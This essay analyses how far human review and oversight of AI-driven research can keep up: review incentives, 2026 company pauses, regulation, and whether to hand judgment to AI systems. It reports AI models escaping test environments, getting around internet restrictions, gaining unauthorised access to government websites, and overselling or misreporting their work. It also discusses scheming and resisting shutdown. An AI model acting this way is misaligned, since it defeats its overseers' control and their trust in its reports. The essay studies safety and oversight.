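If the company checks the work and corrects any fault at no further cost, it earns 100 − 1 − 60, or $39. If it skips the check, it earns 100 − 1 − 10, or $89, on average. When everyone else's losses are included, skipping the check loses $1 on average. The company therefore earns more by skipping the check, even though checking would leave society as a whole much better off.

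In this example, the company would choose to check if it had to pay for more than $600 of the $1,000 in harm, because checking would then be more profitable. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the worst harms.

Catalini and colleagues propose a theoretical model that has not been calibrated to data, so it does not show how much of today's AI work is already in the runaway risk zone. They also identify a further problem with holding AI to the speed of human review, which is that human review may itself slow down. Automation gives junior staff less of the practice they need to become reviewers, and experts help to replace themselves when they turn what they know into training data. They want governments and companies to invest in verification as AI becomes more capable.

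### A race between two developers

Competition gives a careful company another reason to skip review. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to review their AI systems' research. The table shows how much each developer values each outcome, with higher numbers being better.

| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A skips review** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

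If B reviews, A takes the lead by skipping review and gets 4 instead of 3. If B skips, A falls behind by reviewing and gets 1 instead of 2. Skipping is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 2, although each would have preferred that both review and get 3.

A secure lead can change A's choice. If A is a year ahead and a review would take three months, B can't overtake it by skipping review. A then has little to gain from going faster and can avoid the risk of skipping. However, each review uses up part of A's lead, and B still has a strong incentive to skip.

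Monitoring helps when the developers expect to compete over many models. A can promise to review for as long as B does, and to stop reviewing for good if it catches B skipping. B gains one point by skipping now but loses one point in every later round. If after each round there is at least a 50% chance of another, B does no better by skipping. If A takes three rounds to notice, that chance has to be at least about 79%, so prompt inspections help. The promise no longer deters B if B believes that the next model will decide the race, because there may be no later rounds in which B would lose points.

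A legal penalty works even in a single round. Skipping review gains a developer one point whatever the other developer does, so any penalty above one point makes review the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed two points.

The payoffs also depend on what the developers believe. If A and B each believed that unreviewed AI work could ruin their own business, skipping review while the other reviewed might be worth only 2.5 points instead of 4. Each would then choose to review as long as it expected the other to. They would need reassurance that the other was reviewing more than they would need punishment for skipping, which is one argument for letting evaluators work inside both companies.

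### How the companies behaved in 2026

In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The game predicts this behavior for a developer that fears losing its place.

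Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI later slowed some of their work, though no law required it. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and other agents gained unauthorised access to government websites.

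| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date announced |
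| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to develop later ones | 14 days per model |

According to Webtekno, it was still unclear at the end of November whether OpenAI's September pause had ended. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by then, so it had presumably resumed at least some of the paused work.

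The pauses show that a leading company can stop work it considers valuable. OpenAI described the September pause as having "a real competitive cost", and it has since complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. Monitoring is supposed to solve that problem. Most of the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

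OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, whereas Anthropic described its November delay as a precaution. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic has found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. If 100 people did nothing else for six working weeks, each would have to deal with about six problems a day. That could be realistic for small bugs but not for problems that take a week to understand. Anthropic plans to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

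Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as the company winning the AI race when Amodei published his first essay. That timing is consistent with the idea that a lead lets a company be cautious. Karpf argues that it is also a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, since the company proposing the rules was preparing to sell shares and had a lot of money at stake. Amodei himself wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

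Neither company stopped releasing models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both companies say they mean to slow the pace rather than halt. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models. A pause in releases protects the public from a model's faults, but it doesn't stop the company from using the model to build the next one. Elon Musk, whose own company develops AI, similarly thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, which covered his endorsement of Amodei's first essay.

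### Agreements and laws

Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that agreement could be difficult. It could also be illegal, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. He urges companies to set voluntary standards while lawmakers work, because AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

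The main American agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation.

A law could apply the penalty that the game requires. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may make such a law more likely, though Punto Informatico points out that President Trump could veto it. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If courts came to treat human review as part of reasonable care, a company that skipped it would find lawsuits against it much harder to defend.

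Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

Any national rule would leave developers in other countries free to carry on. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither country has promised to slow down. Amodei would combine talks with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, to protect the American lead while companies slow down. Mowshowitz thinks that lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

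Models that anyone can download set a similar limit. Suppose they trail the best models by four months, and a compulsory wait delays the leading companies by 30 days per model, as in the earlier example. After four such waits, the open models would have caught up if their developers had kept their old pace. They might not keep that pace, since some of them learn by copying the leaders. Still, a rule that covers only the leading companies can provide only a limited amount of time, which those companies would have to use well.

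### Medicines and aircraft

In some industries, companies already have to wait for human review. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people generally has to send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The company can't sell the drug until the agency has examined the results, which usually takes at least several months.

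Drug companies don't gain by skipping FDA review, because selling an unapproved drug is illegal and patents protect them while they wait. More funding can also speed up review. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers, and typical approval times roughly halved over the following decade.

AI would be harder to regulate this way than drugs. A drug does nothing while its maker waits for approval, but an unreleased AI model may already be writing its successor's code, so regulators would have to control how companies use models internally, as Amodei proposes. Drug trials also test a fairly clear question, such as whether patients who took the drug lived longer than those who didn't. Reviewers of an AI model have no comparable test of whether it can safely help build the next one.

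Review also lengthens the process proportionally more when development is fast. If a drug takes ten years to develop, a ten-month review adds about 8% to the time. For an AI model developed in four months, the same review would make the whole process three and a half times as long, so the AI company would have a much stronger reason than the drug company to resist it.

Aircraft makers face similarly demanding checks. Boeing first flew its 777X in January 2020, but by 2025 it had put off the first delivery until 2027, partly because certification was taking longer than expected. Airlines want the aircraft and Boeing loses money while they wait, but it can't deliver any until regulators approve the design.

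Safety review in aviation can also fail. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a competing Airbus model, and regulators approved it without fully understanding a new flight-control system. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. American regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

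The 737 MAX went through every required stage of approval, but too much of the knowledge needed to judge it stayed with the manufacturer. An AI regulator could be in the same position if it relied on a company's staff to explain the company's models, and in a worse one if the staff relied on the models' own explanations.

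## What could justify trusting AI judgment that nobody can check?

A patient usually can't judge her surgeon's technique, but she can still have good reasons to trust him. People who understand surgery examined him, most of his earlier patients recovered, and he could lose his licence for carelessness. We would need similar reasons to trust an AI system that answers questions beyond human judgment. Those reasons are harder to get, because no examiner knows the right answers and perhaps nobody has seen how earlier cases turned out.

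Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to train its next model now or spend a year on safety research first. In months of use, nobody has caught the system lying, sabotaging code or exceeding its permissions. That is some evidence that it isn't scheming, but much weaker evidence that its answer is good, because an answer can be bad for reasons that wouldn't have shown up as misbehaviour. The system might put little effort into the question and write something that sounds thoughtful, because such answers have always won approval, or it might try its best and lack the judgment.

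### Conditions for a safe handoff

Redwood Research therefore asks for more than the absence of scheming. The systems must work hard on questions that nobody can grade, including ones so confusing that experts disagree about how to approach them. They must also have the wisdom to answer well when they get little or no feedback from the world, and all of this must remain true as they work. Redwood's essay describes a scenario in which thousands of copies or more work for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. Three months would then equal more than twelve years of human work, and the copies could talk one another into a delusion before anyone read their notes.

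The essay suggests aiming for systems about as capable and wise as the best human safety researchers, but its author admits that nobody knows what level is enough. One objection is that those researchers disagree so much that many of them must be badly wrong. The author replies that poor judgment within the range of reasonable experts would mostly slow the work, perhaps by a factor of five, and that experiments could settle many of the disputes. This is one person's estimate, and someone who thinks some respected experts would make a fatal mistake has no reason to accept it.

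The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect if they could produce better successors. Redwood Research calls the necessary starting point a "basin of good deference". Systems in the basin are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a disaster along the way.

The starting point matters, as an invented example shows. If each generation removes half of the flaws it inherits and adds one new flaw, a system with ten flaws will eventually have descendants with about two. If each generation instead passes on every flaw and adds 20% more, ten flaws become about 62 after ten generations. A system that is slightly too eager to please could start the second sequence by designing tests that a successor with the same flaw would pass.

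The essay expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to reach, or whether it is real at all. It says it is more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. Its guess is that the first systems, if they are good enough, have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month. That figure excludes the chance of failing to build such systems.

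Staying in the basin also takes effort, perhaps very little or perhaps ten times as much as making the systems more capable. If an advance took one month to build and ten more to make trustworthy, a company would need a lead of about ten months, or its AI systems would have to gain time another way, such as by helping to negotiate a slowdown. If there is no basin, people could still hand over other tasks, but not the task of making later handoffs safe.

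### Three ways to hand over

A developer could give one system the whole job of creating safe AI that is far more capable than people. It could instead hand over the work in stages, asking each system only to build and test a slightly more capable successor. Or it could ask a system for advice on whether to trust it with either job.

A single handoff requires trust for the longest time and gives people the fewest chances to reconsider. Handing over in stages makes each step smaller, but a mistake at one step can affect all the later ones.

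Asking an AI for advice looks safest because people still make the decision. They could have the AI investigate for the equivalent of several years and record everything it does, then read samples of the record. A researcher might ask whether it had considered a particular objection, and it would point her to where it had. After a hundred questions like this, she might conclude that more human research would add little. But she would have tested the AI only on objections she could think of. If it had ignored a promising line of research, deliberately or not, the record would contain nothing about it.

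Supporters of a handoff argue that AI should be compared with the people it would replace. Human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms. If AI systems are more capable than those people and at least as trustworthy, removing the people makes the work safer.

That is a fair way to choose between two overseers for the same project, but it doesn't show that the project should go ahead, since a company can also decline to build the next model. Carlsmith, who wants developers to automate alignment research, still considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important.

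### From tasks people can grade to tasks they can't

The main argument for trusting AI on work nobody can check is that good behaviour usually carries over to similar tasks. If a system isn't faking good behaviour, it would be odd for it to behave well on every task people can grade and badly on one that is only slightly different. Developers could therefore proceed in small steps, using a system that has proved itself on three-month projects to help vet one for six-month projects, and so on. Seven doublings would take them from three-month projects to 32-year ones.

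Small steps make it easier to notice a change, but a task can be harder in ways that its length doesn't measure. An accountant whose honesty was real may still run the economy badly as finance minister. And if people can't grade projects longer than a year, AI systems would have to grade the projects in the last five doublings.

Burns and colleagues (2023, cited by Bowkis and colleagues) tested a version of this problem at OpenAI. They imitated people supervising a more capable AI by training a large model on the answers of a much smaller one, which were often wrong. They called it weak-to-strong generalisation when the large model outperformed the small one.

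They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the large model would score 90% if trained on correct answers. If it scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap. With an extra training technique, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks even though its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2. The results were much weaker when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

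The likely explanation is that GPT-4 could already do many of the tasks, and the teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to do. That is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warned that a future system might be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors.

More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers. But measuring the recovered gap requires the correct answers, and nobody has those for a question like whether to wait a year before training the next model.

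Bowkis and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty from safety research. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both tasks require some understanding of why models behave as they do, so training on the first might improve the agent at the second. But if the existing tests measure politeness instead of honesty, the agent will learn to predict politeness. The developers also can't measure how well the agent designs experiments unless they can grade its designs.

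Redwood Research suggests a partial way around this: varying the quality of human supervision and seeing how much the results change. For example, developers could train three versions of a system, with judges spending ten minutes on each answer for the first, an hour for the second and a day for the third. Experts would then spend a month grading all three versions on the same difficult tasks. If the versions did equally well, their behaviour would depend little on the quality of their judges, which would give some reason to trust them on questions where even the best judges fall short. If the ten-minute version did much worse, the one-day version might have similar faults that only better judges could find.

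### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Developers have little experience with AI work they can't understand. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, and that they need AI help mainly because there is so much to read. That claim is harder to defend in mathematics, where hardly anyone can read the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. A computer can check a formal proof, but nobody has an equivalent check for advice on strategy.

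The closest substitute is to test a method of supervision on a task that experts can grade and other people can't, as in the string theory trial Carlsmith proposes. Such a test would show whether the method works when the supervisors know too little, but not whether it works in a field that has no experts.

Researchers can also test a system on problems that have since been solved. They could remove two years of research from its training data and see whether it reaches the same findings. This lets them check its answers, but it favours problems that people could solve and whose solutions they could recognise. To keep the system from distinguishing old problems from new ones, they might also have to withhold so much knowledge that it became a worse researcher.

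Redwood Research proposes testing AI systems against unpublished work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, because some of it may resemble the work that is hardest to check. Unpublished findings would be less likely to appear in the training data, but if an AI disagreed with them, somebody would have to decide whether the AI or the researchers were right.

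Long trials are possible too. A system that will have five months for the real job could spend one month on a practice project, which at 50 times human speed is about four years of human work, but people might need years to judge the result. Redwood's essay predicts that such testing would be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months for it, and much easier if they had a few years.

Researchers could study the computations inside the model instead of grading its answers. They might find a pattern that appears when the model states something it represents as false, or translate reasoning that the model doesn't write down. But Redwood Research points out that they would first have to test the method on behaviour they can check, then show why it should also work on behaviour they can't. A lie detector that works on questions about geography may not work on questions about the model's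 plans. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a bad argument that the model represents as sound, because the model wouldn't be lying.

Another option is to ask several independently built systems and trust the answers they agree on. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they share is right about 94% of the time. If one question in ten misleads both for the same reason, and each still scores 80% overall, the figure falls to about 86%. People can estimate how common shared errors are on questions they can grade, but these errors may be much more common on questions they can't grade, where the systems may have learned from the same mistaken human writing.

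### Judging the judge

All of this evidence faces a regress. People need to be good at judging alignment to decide whether an AI is good at it, but they wanted the AI's help because they weren't good at this themselves. Suppose a panel of physicists in 1880 had trained an AI by approving or rejecting its papers. Most of them believed in the luminiferous aether, which doesn't exist, so the AI would have learned to write convincing papers that treated it as real.

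One answer is to train the system on how careful people change their minds, instead of on what they currently believe. An AI that had learned this might have given up the aether after Michelson and Morley failed to detect it in 1887. Another is Carlsmith's plan to use experimental research to improve the methods for judging everything else.

Both replies weaken the objection. People can know that a method has worked on hundreds of questions without knowing the answer to a new one. But somebody still has to judge whether the new question is enough like the old ones, and the AI's own opinion can't settle that.

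Some critics conclude that a safe handoff is no easier than aligning a far more capable AI directly, because developers would have to recognise bad work and ensure that each generation kept its successors aligned. Supporters reply that human-level systems are easier to test than superhuman ones and, once tested, could do most of the remaining work. The two sides disagree largely about how much of the difficulty comes before the first handoff. If most of it does, handing over saves people little work.

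### Poor work that looks good

The behavior of current AI systems gives a practical reason for caution. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one user's experience, but it fits the trial by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents presented weak results as research findings.

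Companies have a strong commercial incentive to fix such faults, and Redwood's essay on deference predicts that they will succeed on short tasks that people can easily verify. But customers complain only about the bad work they notice, so the pressure to improve is weakest on the tasks where people would need to hand judgment over to AI.

Wei Dai, commenting on a discussion of automated alignment research, suggests that honest incompetence could be a more serious danger than lack of effort. People can see a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks. But even if developers fix this, and their systems seem aligned and try hard, the systems might still be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems and might produce solutions that look good both to people and to the systems themselves. Asking such a system whether it is sure would not help, because it would sincerely answer yes.

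Honest systems don't deliberately behave differently in tests, so their results on problems with known answers are more informative than a scheming system's. Developers can also include problems that have no solution and count how often a system claims to have found one. A system that often does so shouldn't be trusted to make the final judgment on an open problem, even if its intentions are good.

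### Handing over one task at a time

A company can hand work over to an AI system gradually. It could let AI agents choose which experiments to run, while its staff check the results and decide whether to release a model. People could also keep making strategic choices, as Redwood Research suggests, until later systems were ready to make them. This would slow the work down, but the company could start with tasks where mistakes would do little harm, and learn from those mistakes before handing over more.

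Tasks can be less separate than they seem, though. If agents choose all the experiments, they also determine what evidence people will have when deciding on the release. The company could protect that decision by having its staff choose some of the experiments without seeing the agents' list.

Even when people can't check an AI's work, they can decide what the work is for. They don't need to understand a plan for managing AI risk to insist that it not put one company in charge of a country. The AI still has to interpret its instructions, so people should ask what it would do in specific cases and correct it when they dislike the answer. This won't reveal misunderstandings that only show up in cases they didn't think to ask about.

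People can also keep a veto. A person can reject a plan because she doesn't understand it, which takes no expertise. If she always did this, she would never hand over a decision that the veto covered to the AI, but she would also lose any good plans she couldn't follow. If she makes exceptions whenever the AI seems confident, the veto protects her much less. It also doesn't protect her from a danger that the AI failed to mention.

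The most important power for people to keep is the power to withdraw trust later. Redwood Research wants the systems to accept correction and shutdown, and to keep assessing whether people should take back some of the work. People shouldn't leave that assessment entirely to the systems. Before the handoff, they could agree on what would end it, such as a badly wrong forecast, a planted error the systems missed, or a sudden disagreement between systems that used to agree.

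They would also need staff who can still do the work. And if the AI has become powerful enough to resist, people can switch it off only if it lets them. It is therefore safest to test whether people can take a task back while the systems are weak and few tasks depend on them. A company could switch its agents off for a week and have its staff do the work.
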